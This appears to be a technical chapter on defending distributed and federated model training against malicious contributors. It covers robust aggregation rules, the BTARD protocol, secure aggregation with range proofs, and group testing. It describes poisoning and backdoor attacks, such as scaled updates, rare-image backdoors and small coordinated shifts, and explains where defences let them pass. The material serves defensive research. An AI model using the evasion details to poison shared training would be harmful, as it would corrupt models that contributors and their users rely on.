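Suppose $n$ contributors, at most $f$ of them bad, each send an update $x_i$ made up of $d$ numbers, one per parameter. The *coordinate-wise median* handles each parameter $k$ separately and takes the middle value:

$$[\text{median}]_k = \text{median}\left([x_1]_k,\dots,[x_n]_k\right)$$

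The *trimmed mean* also works one parameter at a time. It sorts the $n$ values, discards the $t$ smallest and the $t$ largest, and averages the rest:

$$[\text{trimmed mean}]_k = \frac{1}{n-2t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{n-t}[x_{(i)}]_k$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. *KeTS* (2025) notes that $t$ must be at least the number of bad contributors.

*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, chooses one complete update and ignores the others. It gives each update a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours $N_i$, and picks the lowest:

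$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$$

With $f=1$, each 1 in the example scores 0 and the 100 scores 7 × 99², or 68,607. The score has to leave out distant updates. Otherwise, several bad contributors could send extreme values that drag the overall centre far away, and an accomplice could send an update at that centre and have it selected.

*Centred clipping* comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It starts from a guess $v$, usually the previous round's result, and limits how far each update can pull away from it:

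$$v_{\text{new}} = v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\,\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

If $v$ and the limit $\tau$ are both 1, the report of 100 counts as 2 and the result is 1.1. The coordinator can repeat the calculation, using each result as the new $v$, until the result settles. Gauntlet limits the influence of updates more simply, by scaling them to a common size.

| Rule | Computation grows with | Bad contributors tolerated in theory | Out of 20 |
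|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $n \cdot d$ | none | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $n \cdot d$ | fewer than half | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | $n \cdot d$ | as many as it trims at each end | up to 9 |
| Krum | $n^2(d+\log n)$ | $2f+2<n$ | 8 |
| Centred clipping | $n \cdot d$ per repetition | 10% | 2 |

Krum takes the most computation because it compares every pair of updates, 190 pairs for 20 contributors. The 10% for centred clipping is the share for which Karimireddy and colleagues have a proof, and the rule may well work with a larger share of bad contributors. Their proof also gives a very loose bound, since with 10% bad contributors it allows a squared error up to 400 times the typical squared distance between two honest updates.

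*PoCQ* also describes two practical limits of these methods. The trimmed mean and Krum can only be used if the number of bad contributors is known in advance. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all require someone who can see every update, so they can't be applied directly to protocols that reveal only the sum of the updates.

### What the guarantees assume

The last column shows how many bad contributors each rule can withstand before they can push its result arbitrarily far. Staying below that limit doesn't guarantee an accurate result, because accuracy depends most on how closely the honest updates resemble each other.

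Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest contributors draw their data independently from the same source and that their gradients contain little noise. When two of 20 contributors are bad, the guarantee for Krum requires the true gradient to be about seven times as large as the typical error in one honest contributor's estimate. Quadrupling the batch size only halves this error. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slightly changed version of Krum tolerates any minority of bad contributors, though the constant in its error bound rises from 6.75 with two bad contributors out of 20 to 33 with nine.

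Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that for a well-behaved class of problems, no rule can have an error of a smaller order than

$$\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the bad share and the unit is the sampling error of a single contributor. With 20 contributors and 10% bad, the two terms are 0.10 and 0.22. With 2,000 contributors, the second falls to 0.02 but the first is still 0.10. Recruiting more people therefore doesn't remove the effect of the bad ones if their share stays the same.

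Yin and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean reaches this limit, and that the median does too when each contributor has enough data, but they ignored the number of parameters. Under weaker assumptions about the noise, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that the error of both rules can grow with the square root of that number. With a million parameters, the error could be 1,000 times the best achievable.

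If more than half of the contributors are bad, no rule based only on the updates can help, because the bad contributors can imitate an honest majority. The coordinator then needs something else it trusts. *Bant* (2025), for instance, builds a trust score for each contributor. According to MBZUAI's *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks*, Bant needs only one reliable participant, and it smooths the scores over time because even an honest update sometimes raises the loss.

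### Honest contributors with unusual data

A robust rule can damage a model even when nobody is cheating. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a program to recognise handwritten digits on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, and so on. Sixteen honest contributors each used one image per step. Most of the 16 images usually showed one of the two most common digits, so the median and Krum kept choosing updates about those digits. Both rules reached only 75% accuracy, which matches those digits' combined share of the data. The trimmed mean and centred clipping were not limited to 75%, because they let updates from the rarer digits count.

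The same bias appears with a single number if its distribution is lopsided. In another of their examples, the honest values have a mean of 1.5 but a median of 1.26, and adding contributors doesn't remove the difference. Karimireddy and colleagues advise caution with the median and Krum in language tasks, where gradients often contain rare but very large values.

Limiting the effect of bad updates is harder when contributors bring their own data. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) considers a community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Their updates may look identical, so a rule that discards one would also discard the other. The paper suggests having a few trusted contributors define a safe range. This would make attacks harder, but it wouldn't distinguish the community from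 the attacker, and someone would still have to decide whose views belong in the model.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proposes a partial remedy. The coordinator puts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages, which differ less than single updates do. But this also spreads the bad updates. If four of 20 contributors are bad and the coordinator forms pairs, up to four of the ten pairs contain a bad update, so the bad share can rise from 20% to 40%. *Fixing by Mixing* proposes another partial remedy, which is to average each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule.

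A coordinator that assigns the data can avoid much of this conflict by drawing every contributor's text at random from one large pool, so that honest updates differ mainly by chance. A project that wants to learn from hospitals or communities with different data can't do this without giving up that diversity.

### Small shifts that add up

Bad contributors can also stay within the normal spread of honest updates and all push slightly in the same direction. Suppose honest values for one parameter average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and four of 20 contributors send 0.6 every round. A value of 0.6 looks normal, but the four together lower each round's average by 0.08. Over 100 rounds the total shift is 8, while the honest contributors' random errors largely cancel and add up to only about 1.

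The median, the trimmed mean and Krum use only the current round's updates, so they can't detect such a pattern. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds has this weakness. For some problems, the error under these rules never falls below a certain level, however long training continues.

Their remedy is for each contributor to send a running average of its gradients $g_i$, called *momentum*, instead of the latest gradient:

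$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i+\beta\, m_i$$

Averaging shrinks the random variation in honest updates but leaves a constant push unchanged. In the example, $\beta = 0.9$ reduces the standard deviation of honest values from 0.5 to about 0.11, so a value of 0.6 stands out at 3.5 standard deviations from the honest average. Attackers can respond with a smaller push, but it does less damage.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on an image model with 25 contributors, of whom 5 or 11 were bad, depending on the attack. Momentum generally improved all the aggregation rules, and centred clipping gave the best results in almost every test. They treat backdoors as a separate problem. A backdoor could survive if the updates carrying it are no more unusual than honest ones.

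Tracking past updates only helps if the same contributors stay bad. An attacker who keeps returning under new names has no history to examine. The mix of contributors in an open run also changes each round. If 30 of 100 contributors are bad and ten are chosen at random each round, bad ones form a majority in about one round in 26. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) deals with this by including the latest update from each absent contributor, so that the rule is always applied to the whole group.

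### Combining robust aggregation with random checks

Clipping limits the damage in each round, and random replays can identify contributors who keep causing it so that they can be removed. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) combines the two in a protocol called BTARD, which has no coordinator and doesn't rely on any particular contributor being honest. The training data must be public so that every contributor can repeat anyone else's calculation.

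#### One training step

A public random seed determines each contributor's batch. The contributor calculates its gradient, splits it into $n$ parts and publishes a fingerprint of each part. It then sends the first part to contributor 1, the second to contributor 2, and so on. Each contributor combines the $n$ versions of the part assigned to it by centred clipping and sends the result to everyone. With 16 contributors, each one combines a sixteenth of the gradient, so no machine has to receive every contributor's full gradient.

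A dishonest contributor could return a false result for the part it was assigned. BTARD detects this by checking that the clipped differences from the reported value $v$ add up to zero, as they do when centred clipping has settled. In the ten-number example with $\tau = 1$, clipping settles at about 1.11, where nine differences of about −0.11 cancel one of +1. If the contributor reported 1.5 instead, the sum would be −3.5.

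Real gradients are too large for everyone to check this sum directly, so contributors first commit to their combined parts and then draw a random direction together. Each contributor publishes one number per part, which measures its clipped difference along that direction. The numbers for each part must add up to zero, and a false result would almost certainly make their sum nonzero.

To make the random draw, each contributor commits to a secret string of bits and then reveals it, and the protocol combines the strings. The last contributor to reveal could see an unfavourable outcome and refuse, so the others ban anyone who refuses and repeat the draw.

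#### Checks and bans

The same draw picks one or more contributors to act as verifiers. In the next step, each verifier recalculates another contributor's gradient instead of computing its own. If the fingerprint doesn't match, the verifier accuses that contributor. Everyone then repeats the calculation and bans the accused if the accusation is right, or the accuser if it is wrong.

Some offences, such as failing to send another contributor data, are visible only to the victim. The victim can have the offender removed, but must leave too. Bad contributors gain nothing by abusing this rule while they are a minority. If seven of 16 contributors are bad and one leaves to remove an honest contributor, six of the remaining 14 are bad, so the bad share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

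When seven of 16 contributors are bad and each step has one verifier, the chance that an honest verifier checks a bad contributor is 26% per step. Attackers who continue for many steps therefore soon lose their places. A single bad contributor that cheats only once has a 1 in 16 chance of being checked, and the protocol relies on clipping to keep the damage small.

#### Tests on images

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained a small image model with 16 contributors. Seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them, which usually took fewer than 150 steps. The attacks included reversed or random gradients magnified 1,000 times, gradients computed from wrong labels, outdated gradients and two kinds of small coordinated shift.

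With strong clipping and one verifier per step, the model recovered from every attack except one of the coordinated shifts, which required two verifiers. The older defences failed against most attacks even though they had a trusted server, and one of them, the coordinate-wise median, didn't train the model successfully even without an attack.

BTARD did little harm to honest training. Compared with ordinary averaging, final accuracy was 0.6% lower with strong clipping and 0.1% higher with weak clipping. When only three of 16 contributors were bad, one verifier was enough at either clipping strength. One was also enough when seven were bad but attacked only every tenth step, which kept them in the run longer but made each attack milder.

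#### Tests on a language model

The team then trained ALBERT-large, a compact language model, on Wikipedia text. Without attacks, BTARD raised the loss by at most 1.3%. When seven of the 16 contributors were malicious, some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered in much less time than retraining it to the same point would have taken.

In the largest test, 31 of 64 contributors were bad, and there were four verifiers per step. BTARD banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150. Gorbunov and colleagues ran this test only once for each of two attacks. They also left both kinds of coordinated shift out of all the language tests, because these attacks are hard to run efficiently on separate machines. The evidence that BTARD stops subtle attacks therefore comes only from the image model.

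#### What the protocol costs

One verifier among 16 contributors uses a sixteenth of the group's computing power, and two use an eighth. A training step of the language model took 28.6 seconds. Ten repetitions of centred clipping took 0.6 seconds on a CPU, or 2% of the step time, and 0.06 seconds on a GPU. Ten was about the most that centred clipping needed in normal operation with strong clipping.

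The checks add little communication because the amount depends on the number of contributors, not the size of the model. With 64 contributors, the checks add a few times 64² (4,096) small values per contributor, compared with millions of gradient values.

#### Letting new contributors in

Someone banned from an open run can return under a new name or register many names at once. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest leaving newcomers' gradients out of the model's updates until the newcomers have passed a set number of random checks. If that number is ten and an attacker splits one machine's time equally between two names, each name can do only half its work and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing every check, so the attacker does far better by working honestly under one name.

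This makes influence roughly proportional to computing power, but it is a heuristic, and the team's convergence proofs don't cover it. An attacker with enough computing power can still do honest work for a while, attack, and start again, so the waiting period should be long enough for the model to recover from an attack and make further progress. In the tests, a waiting period of 10% of the training time would have been more than three times as long as the longest recovery.

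### When updates are rare and compressed

BTARD's contributors exchange complete gradients after every step, whereas those in the large internet-wide runs described earlier exchange compressed pseudo-gradients only after many steps. These differences change the problem in several ways.

Longer rounds make honest updates less alike. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that copies of the model drift further apart as the number of local steps grows, which makes their average less useful even without attackers. A robust rule must either accept a wider range of updates, which can let in more harmful ones, or discard more honest work. *Bant* extends its method to local steps, but according to its analysis, training gets worse in proportion to the length of the round.

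Compression makes the median hard to use. Suppose each of 20 contributors uses SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, and sends only the largest 2% of the entries in its update. If the coordinator treats missing entries as zero, the median is zero for every parameter that fewer than half the contributors chose, which is probably nearly every parameter. If the coordinator takes the median only among the entries it received, there may be just one or two values for a parameter, and a single bad contributor can decide the result.

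The discarded entries don't come back later, either. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) gives the update rule for the buffer $e$ of unsent entries:

$$e \leftarrow e-\hat{\Delta}$$

Here $\hat{\Delta}$ is the compressed update, which the contributor subtracts after sending, whether or not the coordinator used it. Centred clipping avoids the problem of missing entries because it shortens the whole update, but a bad contributor could still concentrate its permitted influence on a few parameters.

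Recent tests have come closer to these conditions but have not combined them all. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tests a defence on language models, including one with half a billion parameters, that sort news articles and questions by topic. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) combines robust aggregation with compression, but tests it on an image model, with the data split evenly among ten contributors. The tests include groups in which 40% or 60% of contributors are bad, and the paper's own method can cope with a bad majority because it uses a trusted dataset. Sorting texts or images is a much narrower task than training a general language model from scratch, so success in either setting would be limited evidence about a run like Covenant-72B.

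The older rules now serve mainly as baselines. *PoCQ* still includes Krum, the median and the trimmed mean in its 2026 tests, and gives them an advantage they wouldn't have in an open run by supplying them with every update and the true number of attackers.

BTARD's division of labour could suit a run like Covenant-72B better than its exact protocol. If two of 24 contributors spent each round replaying the work of two others, the checks would use about 8% of the computing power. The results would arrive a round late, but clipping could limit the damage until then. Each contributor would also have to commit to its buffer and its optimizer's averages, as well as its update. BTARD bans anyone whose fingerprint doesn't match exactly, and the language tests used only one type of GPU. With mixed hardware, that rule would ban honest contributors unless the run used one of the methods for identical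 arithmetic or allowed a carefully set tolerance.

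## Testing contributions in groups when each one is private

Replays, loss scores and robust rules such as medians and clipping normally require someone to see each contributor's update. Some contributors can't allow that. Hospitals, for example, may want to train a shared model without showing anyone their patients' records. In *federated learning*, each contributor trains on its own data and sends only its update, but the update can reveal that data. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstruct sensitive training data from updates.

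These contributors therefore want to reveal only the sum of their updates. The sum is enough to train the model, but a coordinator who sees nothing else can't inspect any individual update.

### Masks that cancel

*Secure aggregation* lets contributors reveal a sum without revealing its parts. Suppose contributors A, B and C have updates of 5, 3 and 7. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number: 20 for A and B, 11 for A and C, and 30 for B and C. One member of the pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so C's result of 7 − 11 − 30 = −34 becomes 66.

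| Contributor | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +20, +11 | 36 |
| B | 3 | −20, +30 | 13 |
| C | 7 | −11, −30 | 66 |

The three numbers add up to 115, which wraps around to 15, the correct sum. The 36 on its own tells the coordinator nothing about A's update. In general, contributor $i$ with update $x_i$ sends

$$y_i = x_i+\sum_{j>i}m_{ij}-\sum_{j<i}m_{ji}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the mask that $i$ and $j$ share. *Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) requires at least three contributors. With only two, each could subtract its own update from the sum and find the other's.

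For real updates, each pair of contributors agrees on a short random seed and expands it into a mask with one number per parameter. If a contributor drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so contributors hand out pieces of their secrets in advance that let the others reconstruct the missing masks. Each contributor also adds a private mask. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that the private mask protects a contributor whose upload was only delayed, because the coordinator may have recovered the pairwise masks by the time the upload arrives.

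A thousand contributors form 499,500 pairs. *DisAgg* (2026) describes SecAgg+, a version in which contributors share masks only with a few randomly chosen neighbours, so the server's communication grows with $N\log N$ instead of $N^2$ for $N$ contributors.

The masks also hide cheating. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can submit any erroneous parameters because nobody sees them. If C sent an update of 70 instead of 7, the sum would be 78, and the coordinator couldn't tell who was responsible. A contributor can also ruin the sum by applying the wrong mask.

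### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

RoFL makes each contributor prove that its update isn't too large. For every parameter, the contributor publishes a commitment to its value $w$, hidden by a mask $r$. The commitment has the form $g^w h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum:

$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1}\cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2}=g^{w_1+w_2}h^{r_1+r_2}$$

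The coordinator can combine all the commitments, remove the total mask and recover the total update. Each contributor also publishes $g^r$, where $r$ is its mask, so that the coordinator can check that the masks add up correctly. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the contributor's update $w$ lies within the permitted range without revealing $w$.

RoFL can limit either each parameter or the overall size of the update, $\sqrt{\sum w^2}$. To limit the overall size, contributors also commit to the square of each parameter and prove that the squares add up to less than the limit squared. They still have to prove that each parameter is small, because the arithmetic wraps around and a very large value could otherwise produce a small sum.

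The limit on update size needs to change during training because honest updates shrink as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the median of the sizes that contributors report, since a minority of dishonest contributors can't move the median far.

#### What the bounds stop

Without a limit on the overall size of each update, one contributor can take over the model in a single round. Lycklama and colleagues trained one model to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise objects in photos, with 30 or 40 contributors per round. An attacker multiplied its update by 30 for the digits and 100 for the photos, which made the first model classify sevens as ones and the second classify green cars as birds. Limiting the update's overall size stopped the attack, even when the attacker adapted to the limit. A suitable limit also worked against an attacker who took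 part in every round, with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

#### What they let pass

A small update can still be harmful. The same limits failed when a persistent attacker chose rare images, such as sevens written in the European style or aeroplanes of one particular airline. The attack on the sevens succeeded half the time after 75 rounds, and the attack on the aeroplanes reached the same rate after 500. Honest contributors have few such images, so their updates do little to correct the error. Adding an artificial pattern, as backdoor attacks often do, made common images rare in the same sense, and attacks on them then succeeded too.

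Bounds also become less useful as the number of attackers grows. When about 27% of the contributors in each round of the digit experiment were malicious, the attack on ordinary sevens succeeded more than half the time despite the bound.

Lycklama and colleagues consider persistent attacks unlikely in networks with millions of phones, where the coordinator rarely picks the same phone twice. That reasoning does not apply to a group of 15 hospitals that all take part in every round.

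#### What the proofs cost

The following table shows how long a training round with 48 contributors took, with and without limits on each parameter. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the figures marked with an asterisk.

| Model | Parameters | Secure aggregation only | Proofs for all parameters | Proofs for a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 2 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| Photos | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,216 s* | 131 s |
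| Text | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,386 s* | 1,114 s |

In the last column, the coordinator checks only a random sample of the committed parameters. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a successful attack must push at least 0.5% of the parameters over the limit. About 3,700 checks then reduce the chance of missing the attack to one in 100 million, though an attack confined to a few parameters would usually go undetected. Sampling also doesn't work for limits on the overall size, because one unchecked parameter could make the sum of squares wrap around.

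Sampling saves computation but not bandwidth. An update with 262,000 parameters takes up 51 megabytes, or about 195 bytes per parameter. At that rate, each contributor would upload about 4.8 gigabytes per round for an adapter with 24.9 million parameters and about 14 terabytes for a model the size of Covenant-72B. The method is therefore realistic for small models and perhaps for adapters, but not for complete updates to large language models.

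### Removing invalid updates

In RoFL, one invalid update can spoil the sum, because recovering the sum involves everyone's masks. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *EIFFeL* that the coordinator then has to abandon the round, which lets an attacker block training. Their system removes the invalid update and keeps the rest.

EIFFeL uses *secret sharing*. A contributor hides each number in its update as the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and gives every other contributor a different point on the curve. A large enough group can reconstruct the curve from its points, but a smaller group learns nothing about the number. The contributors jointly check a proof that each hidden update is valid, add up their points for the updates that pass, and send the coordinator only the totals, which it uses to reconstruct the sum of those updates. This works as long as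 fewer than about a third of the contributors are malicious.

EIFFeL can apply any test that works on one update at a time. For example, it can check whether an update points in roughly the same direction as one computed from public data. This would expose a contributor that reversed the sign of its update, which a limit on size would not detect.

This flexibility requires much more communication. With 100 contributors, 10 of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds for updates of 1,000 numbers. Updates of 10,000 numbers took 20.5 seconds and 132 megabytes of communication per contributor, about 70 times as much communication per number as RoFL. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had to compress a photo model's 273,000 parameters into those 10,000 numbers, which lowered accuracy by about 7%. Communication per contributor grows with both the number of contributors and the number of malicious ones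 the system must tolerate.

*OLYMPIA* (2023) describes another system, ACORN, which combines sparse masking between neighbours with zero-knowledge proofs. One version of ACORN can remove invalid updates, but Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) report in *Armadillo* that it needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages for a single sum over 1,000 contributors. The server has to wait for slow devices in each round. Armadillo always needs three rounds. Contributors send encrypted updates, the server adds them up, and a second, much smaller secure sum produces the key that decrypts only the total.

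Armadillo requires about 1.6 times as much computation per contributor as ACORN, but it finished up to 8.9 times faster. Ma and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol and, in their tests, that at most 5% of contributors are malicious. They also note that a malicious contributor can still submit any false update within the permitted range, so faster proofs don't solve the problem of rare images.

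### Finding one bad contributor with fewer tests

A coordinator can learn more about who is responsible from the sums of smaller groups. This is a form of *group testing*, which Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 for screening blood samples. A laboratory mixes several samples and tests the mixture. If the result is negative, everyone in the group is healthy. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each person separately.

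Suppose a share $p$ of contributors is bad and the coordinator forms random groups of $k$. A group contains no bad contributor with probability $(1-p)^k$. The coordinator always runs one test per group, and runs $k$ more if that test is positive. The expected number of tests per contributor is therefore

$$\frac{1}{k}+1-(1-p)^k$$

| Bad share | Best group size | Tests per contributor |
|---|---|---|
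| 0.1% | 32 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.99 |

When 1% of contributors are bad, group testing reduces the number of tests by 80%. When more than about 31% are bad, it takes more tests than checking everyone separately, whatever the group size.

#### Overlapping groups

Dorfman's second stage would reveal the individual updates of everyone in a suspicious group. Testing overlapping groups avoids this. For example, nine contributors can be arranged in a three-by-three grid. The coordinator tests the sum of the updates in each row and each column, for six tests in all. If only the second row and the third column fail, the bad contributor is the one where they cross.

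Working back from group test results to individuals is called *decoding*, and it can be ambiguous. If two contributors in different rows and columns are bad, two rows and two columns fail, which leaves four suspects. Overlapping groups can also weaken privacy. If the coordinator knows the sum of the updates from A, B, C and D and the sum from A, B and C, it can subtract to find D's update.

### FedGT

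In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) applied overlapping groups to federated learning. In their main experiments, they divided 15 contributors into eight groups of four, so most contributors belonged to more than one group. They borrowed the arrangement from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to find damaged bits in a message. The coordinator received each group's sum through secure aggregation and tested it on 100 of the coordinator's own images.

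The test sorts the groups into clusters by their score on the images and by the main direction in which their parameters vary. The coordinator treats the cluster with the best average score as clean and all the others as contaminated.

To decode the results, the coordinator calculates how likely the observed pattern $t$ would be if contributor $i$ were honest or bad:

$$L_i=\log\frac{\Pr(t\mid i\text{ honest})}{\Pr(t\mid i\text{ bad})}$$

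This calculation allows for wrong test results, which Xhemrishi and colleagues assume occur 5% of the time. The coordinator removes contributors whose $L_i$ falls below a threshold and trains on the rest. The researchers ran the group tests only once during training, which roughly doubled the communication in that round.

#### How well it worked

In one experiment, malicious contributors labelled horses as deer. The table shows how often the finished model made the same mistake. The geometric median is a robust aggregation rule that also works with secure aggregation. The last column shows the results for an ideal coordinator who knows which contributors are malicious and removes them.

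| Bad contributors out of 15 | No defence | Geometric median | FedGT | Attackers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 11.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 25.2% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

FedGT nearly eliminated the attack, but it also removed honest contributors. With five attackers, overall accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 78.1% without any defence and 80.5% when the attackers were known. A second version of FedGT, which removes only as many contributors as it estimates to be bad, had an overall accuracy of 79.5%, but its model classified 18.6% of horses as deer.

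Xhemrishi and colleagues also simulated the decoding on its own. Judging by their figures, it makes almost no wrong decisions about the 15 contributors when one is bad, about two when three are, and between four and five when five are. In the last case, a coordinator who removed nobody would make five wrong decisions. FedGT is still useful there because it removes most of the attackers' influence, but its decisions would be a poor basis for fines or permanent bans.

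Across the experiments, between 2.3% and 19.5% of group tests gave the wrong result. The error rate was highest for images of skin lesions, where contributors had different kinds of data and some honest ones made the model worse. When five malicious contributors labelled melanomas as harmless moles, FedGT reduced the rate at which the model made the same mistake from 38.7% to 17.7%, but average accuracy across the types of lesion fell from 60.3% to 54.9%. Hospitals are likely to have such differences in their data, so a coordinator could exclude the patients whose data is most needed to train the model.

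When the attackers tried to lower accuracy by mislabelling everything, the geometric median usually did as well as FedGT or better on the digits and photos. But it needs about three times as much communication per round as ordinary secure aggregation, and it doesn't identify the attackers.

FedGT also fails if every group contains an attacker, which has at most a 20% chance of happening when five attackers are placed at random. A perfect test would then flag every group, and the coordinator would suspect everyone. The comparative test used in the experiments instead always treats the best cluster as clean, even if that cluster is only less contaminated than the others.

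#### The privacy it gives up

Ordinary secure aggregation hides an update among 15, and FedGT reduces this to four. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose the groups so that no combination of the eight sums isolates fewer than four contributors. If three of those four work with the coordinator, they can subtract their own updates and reveal the fourth. The guarantee also covers only the group sums, but the coordinator later learns the sum for all the contributors it keeps. Combining this with the group sums from the same round could in principle isolate fewer than four.

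Larger groups give more privacy but make it harder to identify who made a bad contribution. For 30 contributors, the researchers used 12 overlapping groups of six, which gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among six contributors.

#### Later work

*SMTFL* (2025) takes a simpler approach. It puts contributors into groups of three, measures how each group's combined update affects the model, and gives all three members the same score. Honest contributors grouped with a bad one therefore lose points too, but the coordinator can put the three in different groups in later rounds. If 10% of contributors are bad and groups are random, an honest contributor shares a group with a bad one about 19% of the time, while a bad contributor's group always contains one. Over many rounds, the scores of honest and bad contributors should diverge if the attackers keep attacking.

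Group testing remains a small part of this field. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) still cites FedGT as its example of the approach.

### How groups hide weak attacks

Dorfman's formula assumes that one bad sample always makes the whole mixture test positive, but averaging updates dilutes a bad one. Xhemrishi and colleagues observed that a group's model tends to get worse as it includes more poisoned updates, so a single poisoned update is the hardest to detect.

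Suppose a bad update differs from the honest average by five times the standard deviation of honest updates, and the coordinator flags anything more than three standard deviations away. Testing updates separately catches 98% of the bad ones. Averaging a group of 11 shrinks the effect of one bad update 11-fold, but shrinks the random variation only by $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3-fold. The group's average is then about 1.5 of its own standard deviations from the honest average, and the test catches just 7% of groups that contain a bad update.

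This failure can make the testing look more efficient than expected. With 1,000 contributors, 10 of them bad, the coordinator would find fewer than one of the ten on average, but it would run only about 100 tests instead of the 196 that the formula predicts, because few groups would fail and need a second stage.

If the uncertainty comes from the test itself, as when a coordinator measures the loss on a random sample of text, a larger sample can help. But in groups of 11 the effect is 11 times smaller, so each group test would need $11^2$, or 121, times as much text. There are one eleventh as many groups as contributors, so the first stage alone would take 11 times as much work as testing everyone separately.

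FedGT's results don't establish how well it would detect subtle attacks, because the attackers in its experiments mislabelled whole classes of images. When group tests are combined with bounds, the bounds prevent an attacker from sending an enormous update, but an attack that stays within them is harder to detect in a group.

### When single tests are better

If the updates aren't secret, as in an open run on public text, the coordinator has little reason to test them in groups unless bad contributors are rare and their effects are large. Testing each update individually detects weaker attacks than group testing does, and it doesn't cast suspicion on honest contributors for being grouped with bad ones.

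Grouping also saves no time when testing time grows in proportion to the size of the group. A coordinator can measure the loss of 11 combined updates about as quickly as the loss of one, but replaying the work of 11 contributors takes 11 times as long as replaying the work of one.

For private updates, group tests are most useful against strong attacks by a small minority whose data otherwise resemble everyone else's. When contributors' data differ widely, or when the coordinator needs evidence against a particular contributor, testing updates individually is worth the extra effort. Individual testing doesn't always require revealing the update. Liu and Sharma's attestation program replays training on the contributor's own machine, so the data can stay there, although the fingerprints in its certificate would let others test guesses about what the data contain.

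## Checking contributed data

A replay passes even if the declared data are fabricated, stolen or poisoned, so someone has to check the data separately. Some contributors do no training and only supply text, conversations or labels for others to use.

A verifier may want to know six different things about such a contribution.

| Property | Example of a failure | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
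| Authentic | A clinic invents patient interviews | Original recordings, calls to some of the patients |
| Permitted | A publisher sells articles it doesn't own | Licences and consent forms |
| Original | A contributor sells the same text twice | Matches with other records |
| Correctly labelled | A labeller marks threats as harmless | Second opinions, items with known answers |
| Useful | The text teaches the model nothing new | Effect on a trained model |
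| Free of planted content | A few documents create a backdoor | Searches of the whole dataset, tests of the model |

Passing one of these checks says little about the others. A pirated textbook, for example, may be authentic, accurate and very useful.

### Inspecting a random sample

The sampling formulas and the safeguards for the draw described earlier apply to records as well as to training intervals. But labels usually contain some honest mistakes, so the verifier will want to estimate the error rate instead of looking for a single error. If 6 of 300 labels are wrong, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. With 24 errors in 1,200 labels, the interval narrows to between 1.3% and 3.0%. An inspector who misjudges one correct label in 50 would report 2% errors in a perfect dataset, so a second inspector should check the apparent errors.

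A verifier can find a wrong label by reading a record, but can't tell from the record alone whether the patient exists or agreed to share the interview. The contributor therefore has to provide outside evidence that each selected record is authentic and shared with permission. The verifier should count missing evidence as a failure, because otherwise a contributor could avoid detection by withholding evidence.

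Random samples are bad at finding duplicates. If the verifier draws 1% of the records, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing both members of a given pair. Comparing the sample with the entire dataset raises the chance of finding the pair to about 2%. The verifier should therefore compare all the records with each other, which a computer can do without anyone reading them.

### Finding duplicates

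The verifier finds exact copies by computing a fingerprint of every record and looking for repeats. A contributor can defeat this by changing one comma, so the verifier also has to look for records that are similar but not identical. A common method uses a neural network to turn each record into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that records with similar content have similar lists. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. The verifier treats pairs whose similarity is above a chosen threshold as copies.

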